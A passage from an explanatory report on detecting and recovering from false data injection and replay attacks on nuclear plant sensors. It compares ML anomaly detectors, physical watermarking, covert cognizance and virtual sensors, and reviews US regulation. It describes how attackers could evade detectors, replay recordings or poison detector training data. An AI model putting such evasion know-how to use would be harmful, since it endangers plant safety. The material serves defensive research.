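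An autoencoder compresses readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. If it is trained only on data from normal operation, it should reconstruct normal readings well and strange ones badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the residual. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it sometimes reconstructs false readings accurately.

Physics-based detectors use equations instead of learned patterns. For example, the water entering a tank minus the water leaving it must equal the change in the amount stored. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics-based tool called PRO-AID. It calculates values at points where the plant has no sensor, checks the readings against conservation laws, and estimates which fault best explains a mismatch. It also classifies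 the plant's apparent behaviour as physical, unphysical or a mixture of the two.

Engineers can inspect such equations, and nobody can poison them by corrupting old sensor records. The report's claim that attackers cannot easily get around physical laws holds for an attacker who controls one sensor, but the two matching false readings in the reactor example satisfy the energy balance as well as true readings would.

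### Which kind works best?

The same group at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the broadest comparison. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, used data from a test loop that circulates molten sodium at up to about 650°C. The loop imitates part of a sodium-cooled reactor but has no nuclear core. The researchers chose 214 sensors and setpoints from 11,899 data points, and selected the 30 days with the most consistent data out of several months of recordings.

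The researchers then altered copies of the recordings, which kept the real loop safe and preserved the true readings for comparison. They tested each of four detectors against 15 attack scenarios at five strengths, from 1% to 100% of a maximum, for a total of 300 experiments.

The metric was the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack sample above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

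| Detector | What it examines | Mean AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Sudden shifts in a signal's statistics | 0.785 | 0.721–0.849 |
| LSTM network | Each sensor's pattern over 25 minutes | 0.636 | 0.598–0.674 |
| Dependency analysis | Relationships within 100 pairs of sensors | 0.621 | 0.587–0.655 |
| Autoencoder | All the sensors, compressed to four numbers | 0.580 | 0.542–0.618 |

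The simplest method performed best, but when comparing a normal sample with a falsified one, it still ranked the normal sample as more suspicious about one time in five. The autoencoder did little better than guessing, perhaps because four numbers cannot describe 214 signals well. Many of the scenarios involved abrupt changes, such as temperature spikes and valves that seemed to switch on and off, which favours change-point detection. The methods might rank differently on slow drifts.

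The type of attack mattered as much as the type of detector, and the differences were roughly what the blind spot predicts. Readings that broke physical relationships were easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.903, and temperature spikes scored 0.812. Replays scored 0.643. Data made to look as if they came from another facility, which Blakely and colleagues say kept realistic relationships between sensors, scored 0.611. The lowest score, 0.592, was for readings that gradually became noisier and less precise, as an ageing sensor's might.

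Inconsistencies in the paper cast some doubt on its exact figures. It gives the number of scenarios as 15 in its abstract and 12 in its list of contributions, but its scenario table has 16 rows. The abstract also lists coordinated attacks on several sites as the most detectable, at 0.739, although the text gives two higher scores. The group's longer report, from September 2025, covers 12 scenarios and 243 experiments, yet its four averages match the paper's to three decimal places. Another 57 experiments would very likely have changed at least one of them, so the averages probably come from the smaller set.

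Stronger attacks were not consistently easier to detect. Only six of 12 scenarios showed a meaningful link between strength and detection, and for some, such as delays that spread from sensor to sensor, stronger attacks were harder to detect. Part of the explanation may be that the data had one value every 30 seconds, so the weakest delay, at 0.3 seconds, and the weakest replay, at 18 seconds, would hardly show up. That doesn't explain why stronger attacks were sometimes harder to detect.

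Blakely and colleagues suggest that an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 is good enough for automated responses. This seems premature for a nuclear plant, where a needless automatic response could cause a disturbance. An AUC doesn't measure how often needless responses would occur.

### Detection before harm

A detector need not catch every false reading if it catches the dangerous ones in time. Dahm and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let Δ be the size of the difference between the false readings and the true ones, ε the smallest difference that the detector can notice, and ε_H the smallest that can cause harm. Detection succeeds if the alarm comes while

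ε < Δ ≤ ε_H

By this standard, missing a falsification smaller than ε is acceptable because the readings are still close to the truth. A detector is poor if its ε is larger than ε_H, because harm can then begin before any alarm.

A detector in use cannot measure Δ because it doesn't have the true readings, so it measures the residual instead. In the reactor example, Δ was 20 percentage points of power while the residual stayed at −0.5°C. False readings that are close to the model's predictions are harmless only if those predictions are close to the true values.

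The researchers tested their own detector on eight signals from PUR-1: the neutron count, its rate of change, the positions of three control rods, and whether each rod was moving. A GRU network learned from normal operation to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. The simulated attacker then falsified one, two or five of the signals so that the reactor appeared to shut down while it was still at high power.

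When the detector applied a simple threshold to each second's residual, its accuracy during the attacks was about 66 to 77%. Accuracy rose to 93% when it averaged the residual over the last five seconds and the last 60 seconds and raised an alarm if either average was too high. False positives stayed below 1% in normal operation, in rapid power changes and in 11 real scrams.

The 93% is less impressive given that a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 66% of the time, since the published figures imply that only about a third of the test data was under attack. The tested detector caught 81% of the attacked seconds. Most of those it missed came at the start, before the falsified power reading began to fall. Dahm and colleagues report that it detected the falsification every time once the fall began, which matters more to an operator than the share of seconds it caught.

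Even in the hardest test, the detector had an important advantage because the three signals for rod movement were genuine. The reactor therefore seemed to shut down with no rod moving. The result is good evidence that software can spot such a contradiction within seconds, but not that it would spot an attack that removed the contradiction.

### Which sensor is false?

An alarm is more useful if it also identifies the suspicious sensor. Both PUR-1 studies use Shapley values for this, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here, the method divides the prediction error among the signals.

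A detector that reads two signals, A and B, might report an error of 10. The software replaces one or both signals with baseline values, which represent what the signal should look like, and recalculates the error. If the error is 6 with only A's actual readings, 2 with only B's, and 0 with neither, then restoring A's readings adds 6 when they are restored first and 8 when they are restored after B's. A's Shapley value is the average, 7. B's readings add 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the full error of 10, and A's larger share makes it the first signal to investigate.

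Dahm and colleagues used the current power with no rod movement as the baseline, instead of the usual long-term average of the signal, because a reactor at full power would not suddenly drop to its average power.

Researchers added simple rules about which signals must agree. For example, a rod's position should change only when the rod is moving, and the neutron count should change at the measured rate. When only the count was false, every flagged sample broke the rule linking the count to its rate. When five signals were false, 94% broke the rod rule. With two false signals, the best rule caught only about 25%. No real scram or rapid power change broke any of the rules.

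The paper treats two broken rules in succession as proof of false data injection, on the grounds that neither a malfunction nor a physical event could cause them. That seems too strong, because a position sensor stuck at one value would also contradict the signal that the rod is moving.

Vasili and colleagues point out that the earlier method also has a limit in that it predicts a single critical signal, so it may fail if the attacker targets that signal. Their detector is an autoencoder that rebuilds nine signals together. In tests with one to six replayed signals, it correctly identified the replayed signals every time and detected at least 95% of each signal's replayed period. A clear pattern took about ten seconds to emerge, and the detector kept flagging the signals for about ten seconds after the replay ended. On normal data, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the time steps.

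The rod-movement signals stayed genuine here too. The method also used the expected course of a scram as its baseline, so it works only when a scram is known to be under way. At PUR-1, the operator's button press provides that information. In an accident that nobody has diagnosed yet, there may be no expected course to compare the readings with.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

Other detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, and they have produced the highest scores. *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024), an NRC-sponsored report, gives the clearest warning about those scores. It combined 67 process signals from PUR-1 with 11 signals from its computers and network. It used separate classifiers to determine whether the process data were abnormal, whether someone was flooding the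 network with traffic, and whether an abnormality came from false data or something else.

The report scores them with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right (precision, P) with the share of attacks caught (recall, R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The researchers then tested the classifiers on new data, in which the attacker falsified different channels from those in the training examples.

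| Question | F1 on familiar data | F1 on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal? | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| Is someone flooding the network? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False data or another cause? | 1.00 | 0.34 |

On the new data, the classifier that detects abnormal readings missed 361 of 1,540 attacked samples. The classifier that identifies the cause had a perfect score on familiar data, but on the new data it labelled every sample as false data, including all 5,981 that had another cause.

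The network classifier achieved its perfect score only after the researchers corrected an error. At first, it performed poorly on the new data because it had learned to rely on a computer's processor temperature, which happened to be higher when the researchers recorded normal operation than when they recorded attacks. When they later recorded new attacks while the processor was hot, the classifier labelled them all as normal. The researchers found the error because they could inspect the structure of their model, a random forest. They warn that the same kind of error could go undetected in models that are harder to inspect.

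The study by Chatzidakis and colleagues is also weak evidence that software can tell attacks from malfunctions. Data on real malfunctions are hard to obtain, so the researchers used a copy of the data from one of their attacks as the "malfunction". They conclude that AI separated cyber events from other events "with reasonable performance", but no software could separate two identical sets of readings.

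A similar caution applies to *Wavy-attention network for real-time cyber-attack detection* (Ayodeji, Di Buono and colleagues, 2024), which used Asherah, the IAEA's simulator of a pressurised water reactor, to falsify readings of the pressuriser's pressure and water level and the average coolant temperature. The paper's network classified normal operation and the three attacks with 99% accuracy. An ordinary convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the data, reached 90%, a standard LSTM 77%, and an LSTM that reads the data in both directions 91%.

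The test covered only eight variables and only attack types the network had seen in training. Each type affected a different sensor, so the network could have told the types apart by learning which sensor looked odd. Ayodeji and colleagues credit much of the improvement to an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. But when they removed the branch of the network that contained it, accuracy was still 99%.

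### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The studies differ in their data, in how large and obvious the attacks were, and in whether the detector had been trained on similar ones, so a detector with 99% accuracy is not necessarily better than one with an AUC of 0.785.

| Study | Source of the data | Attacks in the training data? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blakely and colleagues | Sodium loop, altered copies | No | Mean AUC of 0.580 to 0.785 |
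| Dahm and colleagues | Research reactor, altered copies | No | 93% accuracy, 81% of attacked seconds caught |
| Vasili and colleagues | Research reactor, altered copies | No | 96 to 98% accuracy during replays |
| Chatzidakis and colleagues | Research reactor, altered copies and real network attacks | Yes | F1 from 0.34 to 1.00 on new data |
| Ayodeji and colleagues | Simulated power reactor | Yes | 99% accuracy |

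As with rare faults, accuracy depends on how much of the test data is under attack. A detector that catches 80% of attacked samples and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will have higher accuracy when fewer of the samples are attacked.

| Share of samples under attack | This detector's accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 93% | 67% |
| 1 in 31 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

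The detector is equally good in every row. In the last row, which is closest to a working plant, switching it off would improve accuracy. A plant owner would learn more from how long the detector takes to notice an attack that matters, and how many false alarms it raises in a month, than from its accuracy.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A detector that checks the readings once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If 1% of those checks produce a false alarm, the detector raises about 14 false alarms a day. A plant with separate detectors on 50 machines would have about 720 a day.

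Attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. Suppose a plant suffers one hour-long attack a year, and the detector catches 80% of the attacked minutes but wrongly flags about 1% of normal ones. It would raise 48 correct alarms a year and more than 5,200 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

Blakely and colleagues set the alarm thresholds for two of their detectors so that 15% of the training data exceeded them. With one check every 30 seconds, that would produce about 430 false alarms a day in normal operation. The detectors' AUC scores don't depend on the threshold, which is one reason a detector with a respectable AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

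Requiring several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If false positives on single readings were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million checks, or roughly once every two years. Such runs are more common in practice because unusual operation or a faulty sensor can last for hours. Waiting for three readings also delays the alarm and misses any falsification that lasts only two minutes.

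Real plants produce many odd readings even without an attack. Chatzidakis and colleagues counted 107,555 outliers, about 0.8% of the data recorded while PUR-1 was operating. They suggest causes such as electromagnetic interference or a bubble striking a temperature sensor. Room temperature and other irrelevant signals also changed from day to day and confused some of the models.

A detector that runs one check a minute could wrongly flag only about 0.002% of checks to keep false alarms to one a month. Proving that it meets this target would take many months of normal data, but Dahm and colleagues used a normal dataset covering about 56 hours.

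### Can software tell an emergency from an attack?

Emergency readings are abnormal, so a detector trained on ordinary operation may flag true readings as false when operators most need them. If operators trusted the detector, they might dismiss correct instruments, as staff did at Three Mile Island.

One solution is to include emergencies in the training data. In *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Detection of Manipulation Attacks*, Bae, Shin and Lee (2024) trained a detector on 1,153 simulated emergencies totaling more than 600 hours. The simulations covered coolant leaks, broken steam generator tubes and unnecessary reactor trips, and included the operators' actions. The detector monitors 24 readings that operators use to check the plant's main safety functions.

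The researchers began with an ordinary autoencoder, which caught most manipulations but sometimes reconstructed the false signals accurately and missed them for a while. In the autoencoder's compressed version of the data, the missed cases formed a cluster far from the normal samples. The improved version therefore checks both the reconstruction error and whether a sample's compressed values are close to those of normal data. It models the normal values with a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions and raises an alarm when a new sample is very unlikely under all of them.

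The new detector was tested on two manipulations. The first swapped the water level readings of a damaged and an intact steam generator, which could lead operators to isolate the wrong one. The new detector detected this 100 seconds sooner than the plain autoencoder, with both set to wrongly flag 1% of the training data. It was also faster on the second, in which the pressuriser level reading falsely stuck at 0% after an unnecessary trip.

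The approach is promising because it addresses the conditions in which a false reading would do the most harm. But the test covered only two manipulations on a simulator, and Bae and colleagues state that the detector cannot tell deliberate manipulation from sensor failure, calibration or a real physical event.

Training a detector to treat more kinds of accident as normal also lets an attacker fake more of them without setting it off. A complete, consistent set of readings from a simulated accident might pass as genuine even if the real plant were running normally. The detector might also still flag genuine readings from a real accident that the simulator had never produced.

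The PUR-1 detector rarely confused real scrams with attacks, but scrams at a small research reactor are familiar and predictable, unlike an accident with a damaged core and failing instruments.

Network data could help distinguish attacks from other causes of abnormal readings. Bae and colleagues recommend combining their detector with one that looks for suspicious network traffic, and Dahm and colleagues note that inserting false data may slow transmission. An attack is more likely if both the readings and the traffic look wrong. However, normal traffic doesn't rule out an attack, because someone can heat a sensor or change its calibration without sending anything over the network.

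In the first minutes of an emergency, operators need to know which reading to distrust and what to use instead. They may not need to know whether the sensor is broken or someone has falsified its reading. A detector in a control room should therefore mark a reading as doubtful without hiding it or blocking a protective action. The cause matters later, because replacing a sensor will not remove an intruder who controls the gateway.

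### Attackers who adapt

None of these studies tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and adjusted the false readings to avoid it. Dahm et al. and Chatzidakis et al. explicitly assume that the attacker knows nothing about the AI system. The Argonne scenarios followed patterns the researchers had set in advance, and the two simulator studies used a few fixed manipulations.

This omission matters because a capable attacker, unlike an accidental fault, would try to avoid detection. Someone with a copy of the detector could use it to choose false readings that raise no alarm. An attacker who could see only the alarms might still learn roughly where the threshold lies. Like the heat exchanger models that Roy and colleagues tested, the detector is a trained model and may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

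In a more demanding test, researchers who know exactly how the detector works would try to push the readings as far from the true values as they could without triggering an alarm. If the largest undetected error were too small to cause harm, the detector would meet the standard that Dahm and colleagues propose, even against a well-informed attacker. The researchers would also have to report the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every reading would miss no falsified ones.

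The detector also adds equipment that could be attacked. Chatzidakis and colleagues warn about corrupted training data and flaws hidden in open-source software. They also warn that a detector needs regular retraining as the plant changes, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison its data.

Keeping the algorithm secret would make an attack harder, but suppliers and employees may know it, and the PUR-1 researchers have published their code. A better protection is to give the detector a reading that the attacker cannot alter, from a sensor with its own wiring and no remote settings. In the PUR-1 tests, the rod-movement signals served as this reading. An attacker who knows how the detector works still has to make the false readings agree with that sensor's true ones. Another option is watermarking, which adds small, known disturbances to the plant's signals so that old recordings no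 longer match.

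## Can a plant test its own sensors and keep running after an attack?

The detectors in the previous section only watch the readings. A plant can also test a sensor by disturbing the process slightly and checking that the reading responds. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares replay attacks to intruders playing back old security video during a break-in. A guard who suspected this could wave at the camera and look for the wave on the screen.

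### Why a replay can leave no residual

Suppose a pump removes water from a tank at a constant rate while a controller adjusts the inflow. Let x be the difference in centimetres between the level and its target, and u the change in level that the controller orders for the next time step. Random disturbances, w, also move the level, typically by about 1 cm (a variance of 1):

next x = x + u + w

The controller corrects half the gap x at each step, so u = −x/2. A detector predicts that the next reading will be x + u, so the residual is w.

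In a replay, the controller receives old readings and sends the same commands it sent when the attacker recorded those readings. The old readings therefore fit the predictions as well as they did the first time. The residual is the old w, which has the same statistics as the new w.

Meanwhile, nothing is controlling the real tank. Even if the attacker did nothing else, the tank's level after 100 steps would typically be about 14 cm from where it started. Its usual deviation from the target is about 1.2 cm.

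Mo and Sinopoli published the general result in 2009. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, explain that it has a condition. Many controllers work from a running estimate of the plant's state, which doesn't quite match the recording when the replay begins. In a one-variable system, each step multiplies this mismatch by

(a + bL) × (1 − K)

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains if the controller does nothing, b is the effect of a control order, L is how strongly the controller responds, and K is the share of each residual that is added to the estimate. In the tank, a and b are 1 and L is −1/2. If K is 1/2, the factor is 0.25, so a mismatch of 4 cm shrinks to 0.06 cm in three steps and becomes too small to detect. If the factor were larger than 1, the mismatch would grow until the detector caught the replay on its own.

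### A secret random signal

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is for the controller to add a small random signal, d, to each order:

u = −x/2 + d

This signal is a physical watermark. It averages zero, so it doesn't push the level in either direction over time. A genuine reading responds to the latest value of d, but a recording contains the response to an old one:

residual during a replay = old w + old d − new d

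Suppose the level is 2 cm too high. The controller's command lowers it by 1 cm and the secret signal raises it by 0.5 cm, so the detector predicts a reading of about 1.5 cm, which a working sensor gives. If the secret signal was −0.5 cm when the attacker made the recording, the replayed reading is about 0.5 cm.

If d has variance q, a replay raises the variance of the residual from 1 to 1 + 2q. But d also raises the variance of the real level in normal operation, by a factor of 1 + q. The table shows the trade-off for a detector that sums 100 squared residuals, with a threshold that gives a false alarm in 1% of such sets.

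| Typical size of secret signal | Increase in the level's usual deviation | Residual variance during a replay | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 1% |
| 0.2 cm | 2% | 1.08 | 4% |
| 0.5 cm | 12% | 1.50 | 74% |
| 1 cm | 41% | 3.00 | Over 99% |

With no watermark, the chance of an alarm during a replay equals the false-alarm rate, so the alarm carries no information.

A better detector makes a small signal more useful. The best one that Liu and colleagues describe also uses the past values of d to judge whether a residual looks like ordinary noise or like noise with the latest secret signal missing. In the tank, just checking whether the residuals move opposite to d would raise the 4% in the second row to almost 40%.

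The price in control quality is

extra cost = (V + b²S) × q

where V is the penalty for moving the valve and S is the long-run penalty for a deviation in the level. Both the cost and the increase in the squared residual are proportional to q, so an engineer can't have one without the other. In a plant with several valves, the best design moves them all in one fixed combination, chosen to give the most detection for the least disturbance.

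*Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) cites a scheme that switches the watermark on only periodically, which reduces the loss of control performance before an attack. However, a replay that begins while the watermark is off can go unnoticed until the watermark is switched on again.

Another design passes each sensor's output through a secret filter, which the receiving computer reverses, and leaves the valve alone. According to Liu and colleagues, this doesn't affect control in normal operation and can identify which sensor's readings are false. But like a signature, the filter protects a reading only from the point where it is applied.

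A watermark on the valve is more useful here because it passes through the water and the sensor before it reaches the detector. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a sensor that is itself malicious. Such a sensor can't add significant distortion without failing the test, because it has no access to the watermark's random signal. This partly addresses the problem that cryptography cannot authenticate the measurement itself.

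The test would still pass a tank sensor with a constant error of 10 cm once the error was in place, because the sensor would report every change correctly. Calibration against a reference instrument is a better way to find such an error. A stuck sensor would fail, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the plant. Dahm and colleagues credit Zhao and Smidts (2020) with adding a second detector to separate false data injection from other anomalies.

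### Hiding the check in the plant's own data

At Purdue University, the nuclear engineer Hany Abdel-Khalik and his students developed a different active defence, which they call covert cognizance. The university's *Purdue researchers create ‘self-aware’ algorithm to ward off hacking attempts* explains that control models handle thousands of variables, only a fraction of which affect the results. The software makes tiny changes to the others, and these changes form a hidden signal that other components can check.

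The signal comes from random noise in the hardware, such as fluctuations in temperature or power consumption, and never repeats. An attacker with a perfect copy of the plant's model could produce believable readings but not the hidden signal that should accompany them.

The hidden signal can also carry backup copies of measurements. Sundaram, a member of the group, gives the example of recovering the reactor's true power from data in the steam generator, so the reactor can keep running while a security team deals with the intruder. In principle this is better than estimating the power, because the recovered value is a stored copy of a measurement. This fails if the attacker has also overwritten the steam generator's data.

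*Covert Cognizance*, a project page from CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, claims that any falsification will "necessarily destroy" the method's hidden signal. It also claims that the method does not affect how well the plant runs, and that its secrecy matches that of a one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if its random key stays secret and is used only once.

These guarantees depend on conditions that a working plant may not meet. The software has to record the hardware noise to use it, so anyone who could read that record would have the key. Abdel-Khalik told Purdue University that not even an insider would know the noise, because the system records it automatically, but an employee with access to the computer might still be able to read it. Ordinary data cleaning could also erase the hidden signal and make genuine readings look false, for example if a gateway averages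 60 readings into one.

The group's published work had focused on nuclear reactors. When Purdue University described that work, the group had yet to integrate it with test beds of physical sensors and actuators, so the evidence is much weaker than the claims.

| Method | What the attacker must not know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random signal on control orders | The current random signal | A constant offset |
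| Secret filter on sensor output | The filter's settings | An error that arises before the filter |
| Covert cognizance | The recorded hardware noise | An error that arises before the software adds the hidden signal |

All three can work even if the attacker has a good model of the plant, which is their main advantage over passive detection. *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants* (Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, 2018) warns that much of the engineering knowledge is public and that an attacker can fill in missing details by watching the readings.

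The random signal is harder to keep secret if the attacker can also read the orders sent to the valves, because those orders contain it. Liu and colleagues report that Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found a class of attacker that the original watermarking schemes miss, and proposed using several watermarks at once. A plant should therefore protect its control orders as carefully as its sensor readings.

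### Would an operator accept deliberate disturbances?

Li and colleagues recommend keeping the disturbances within the plant's normal noise so that they don't affect its behaviour. *Real-Time Monitoring for Detection of Adversarial Subtle Process Variations* (2022) adds that they must not follow a pattern that an attacker could learn by watching. In the tank example, a signal of 0.2 cm is barely noticeable among normal disturbances of 1 cm, but it takes much longer than a larger one to expose a replay.

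Watermarking can wear out valves. A valve that receives a new random command every second makes up to 86,400 extra movements a day, and a worn valve may be a greater risk to the plant than a replay attack. Dahm and colleagues object that watermarking also reduces control efficiency. They add that most published methods assume a linear system or steady operation, neither of which fits a reactor that changes its power to follow demand.

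An operator might reasonably accept a short test at an unpredictable time each day, on a valve with plenty of margin while the plant is steady. Random movements of control rods at full power would be much harder to justify, as would any added disturbance during an emergency, when operators need to see how the plant responds to their own actions. The auxiliary rod at Purdue's research reactor would be a sensible place for a first trial because it can change the power only slightly.

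Most of today's IIoT sensors can't use this defence. A vibration sensor whose readings go only to a maintenance engineer, for example, has no control loop to carry the signal. Staff can still check, at no cost, that its reading changes when they start the pump or change its speed, but an attacker who knows the schedule could replay a recording of an earlier start.

### Carrying on without the false reading

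When a test or detector raises an alarm, the controller still needs a value to work with. Yoo, Mohler and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Healing Control of Nuclear Power Plants Under False Data Injection Attacks*, propose a response in three stages:

1. An autoencoder detects the false data.
2. The affected controller continues with a value that an autoencoder infers from the plant's data.
3. If that controller can't do its job, a reinforcement learning model uses another controller, one that is not under attack, to bring the plant back to a safe state.

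The researchers tested this strategy on a simulator of a generic pressurised water reactor, with false data aimed at the water level in a steam generator. It brought the simulated plant back to normal operation in various cases.

The result is encouraging because the steam generator's level affects heat removal and the design has a fallback for when the inferred value isn't enough. But the attacks targeted only one quantity, so they are little evidence of what would happen if someone also falsified the readings used to infer it. The third stage should be tested more than the others, because a learned controller would take over when the plant was least like normal operation.

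In *Simulation and Mitigation of False Data Injection Cyberattacks*, El-Genk and Schriener (2025) studied a harder setting, a small space reactor during start-up, and found their countermeasures effective, again in simulation. No technician can replace a sensor in space, so the case for automatic recovery is stronger there than at a staffed power plant.

### How an inferred value goes wrong

Software that infers a reading from other instruments is called a virtual sensor. One kind uses a physical balance, so if a tank's level gauge fails, it can take the last trusted volume, add the measured inflow and subtract the measured outflow. Suppose both flows are 100 litres a second, but the inflow meter reads 1% high. The inferred volume then rises by a litre a second while the real volume stays the same. The error reaches 60 litres after a minute and 3,600 litres after an hour, so the plant should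 use the inferred value only for a limited time.

Another kind of virtual sensor learns from past data how the readings move together. *Real-Time Monitoring for Detection of Adversarial Subtle Process Variations* describes a design by Zhang and Coble that predicts a suspect sensor's reading from those of a group of other sensors. If the predicted and reported readings differ too much, a second model calculates what commands to send to the actuators. Such a virtual sensor need not drift with time, but it relies on the plant behaving as it did in the training data.

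The calculation must also exclude the suspect reading. If an autoencoder's inferred level depends 20% on the level gauge, a gauge that reads 10 cm too high makes the inferred level 2 cm too high. An attacker could make up for the smaller error by falsifying the gauge reading by a larger amount.

A worse mistake is to replace the wrong sensor. In the reactor example in the previous section, the coolant warms by 0.3°C for every 1% of power. The power reading falsely says 81%, while the true warming is 29.8°C. If the software distrusts the power reading, it infers a power of about 99%, which is nearly right. If it distrusts the warming instead, it replaces 29.8°C with

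0.3 × 81 = 24.3°C

The repair leaves both values wrong but in agreement, which removes the residual that set off the alarm and hides the attack.

Inference can also fail when every remaining reading is correct. If the coolant flow suddenly halves, the coolant warms by 0.6°C for every 1% of power instead of 0.3°C. At 60% power the real warming is 36°C, but a virtual sensor trained at full flow reports 18°C. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same kind of mistake with the pressuriser level.

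In an emergency, a detector may flag a true reading as false, and the virtual sensor would then replace it with a more normal value. The display should show the original and inferred readings side by side, clearly labelled. The software should stop inferring values when the other readings fall outside the range it was trained on.

### The Idaho test of an autonomous controller

Automatic recovery matters more when nobody is at the controls. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), from Idaho National Laboratory, gives more detail on the experimental control system with four digital twins mentioned earlier. The Georgia Institute of Technology built the test bed, which connects a simulated pressurised water reactor to a real industrial controller, the autonomous system, a database of training data and a computer that simulates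 the attacker.

One digital twin monitors the plant for malfunctions, and another selects a control strategy to match. Two more classify a component's state and forecast its behaviour, including the flow in a steam generator.

Spirito and Lamb carried out 18 attacks, three kinds on each of three twins, in both the hand-designed and automatically designed versions. The overall results were similar, so they conclude that neither approach is inherently more secure. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 18 attacks on one simulated plant, with the risks rated qualitatively.

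Although the two kinds of model tied overall, the automatically designed ones were more robust to false live readings, and the hand-designed ones were more robust to corrupted training data. A plant might therefore use one kind to check or replace the other, but it would have to protect and maintain both.

These tests compared the likelihood and impact of attacks, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for judging recovery. A recovery test would also have to measure how long the plant took to reach a safe state and how far it strayed on the way.

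### Choosing what to do after an alarm

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor | Several independent sensors agree against it | Discarding the true reading |
| Substitute an inferred value | Steady operation, trusted inputs, a short gap | Hiding a real change in the plant |
| Hand over to a person | Time to act and independent instruments to check | Overloading or misleading the operator |
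| Fall back to simpler control | The AI or its network is suspect, but a local sensor is sound | Giving the simpler controller the same false reading |
| Shut down | Nobody can confirm that a safety limit is being met | Losing production and still needing to remove heat |

Ignoring a sensor is the mildest response, and a plant with redundant channels can often do it without interrupting operation, but it reduces the margin against an attacker. With two-out-of-four voting, removing one honest channel by mistake cuts the number of channels an attacker must falsify to block a scram from three to two.

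A handover to an operator works best if the controller first holds the equipment in a stable state. The operator needs to know the valve's present position, the last reading that staff trust, and how long the plant can stay as it is. There is time for this when a room is warming slowly, but when a quantity can reach its limit in seconds, the automatic response has to come first.

Simpler control could mean leaving a valve in its last position, or switching from an AI model to a conventional controller with a hardwired sensor. Switching sensors matters more than switching controllers, since either controller would act on a false reading.

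*Cybersecurity in the Pur-1 Nuclear Reactor* describes such a fallback, tested in a simulation of Purdue's reactor. Several controllers run different versions of the same code, so a malicious message should crash at least one of them. A comparator then switches to the output of an isolated controller. In the simulation, the reactor kept running after receiving a malicious message containing a scram command. This would prevent a costly false shutdown, but only if the system never mistakes a genuine scram command for a malicious one. The system would also miss a false temperature reading in a valid message, because that message wouldn't crash any of the controllers.

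Shutting down is the safest choice for the core when nobody can determine the value of an important safety quantity, as long as cooling afterwards doesn't depend on the same suspect readings. But it is a poor automatic response to every detector alarm. At Dudenhoeffer's figure of $1 million to $2 million a day, one false alarm a month would cost $12 million to $24 million a year, even if each shutdown lasted only a day. An attacker could also easily cause shutdowns by sending obviously false readings.

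The order of responses should therefore depend on how much time the plant has and what independent information remains. If a backup sensor agrees with the plant's other instruments, staff can ignore the suspect reading and investigate. If only an inferred value is available, staff can use it briefly while they find another measurement. If they can't find one before the inferred value reaches its time limit, they should reduce power or shut down.

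Staff also have to decide when to use the original sensor again. Readings may return to normal only because the attacker has stopped. Before reconnecting the sensor, staff should find the cause, check the sensor against a reference instrument, and roll back any models retrained on the false data.

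## What do regulators and standards require?

Nuclear regulators mostly require a result, such as protecting a safety system against cyber attack, and let the plant's owner choose the method. They rarely require a particular detector or backup sensor. Laws and licences bind the owner directly. Guidance describes a method the regulator will accept, and international standards are voluntary until a law, licence or contract requires them.

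### The US cyber security rule

The main US rule is 10 CFR 73.54, which the NRC adopted in 2009. It requires owners of nuclear power plants to protect digital systems and networks that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness, including communications with outside authorities. It also covers support equipment if compromising it would harm any of those functions. The rule applies to attacks that damage the integrity of data or software, so it covers false data injection, although it doesn't use the term.

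Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to comply. The owner lists the plant's critical digital assets, meaning devices whose compromise could harm a protected function, and applies security controls to them. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) explains that owners can instead use NEI 08-09, an industry-written guide. Neither guide is law, but an owner must follow the cyber security plan it bases on either one.

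The table applies the rule's wording to five sensor feeds. An NRC inspector might disagree about the last three.

| Feed | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| Containment pressure, sent to the protection system | Yes, it serves a safety function |
| Radiation levels, sent to outside authorities in an emergency | Yes, it serves emergency preparedness |
| Turbine vibration, sent to an automatic shutdown system | Probably, because a turbine trip can disturb the reactor |
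| Vibration of a containment fan, sent only to maintenance software | Depends on the owner's analysis |
| Old fan readings, held by a supplier to train a model | Probably not, unless the owner counts the supplier's system as support equipment |

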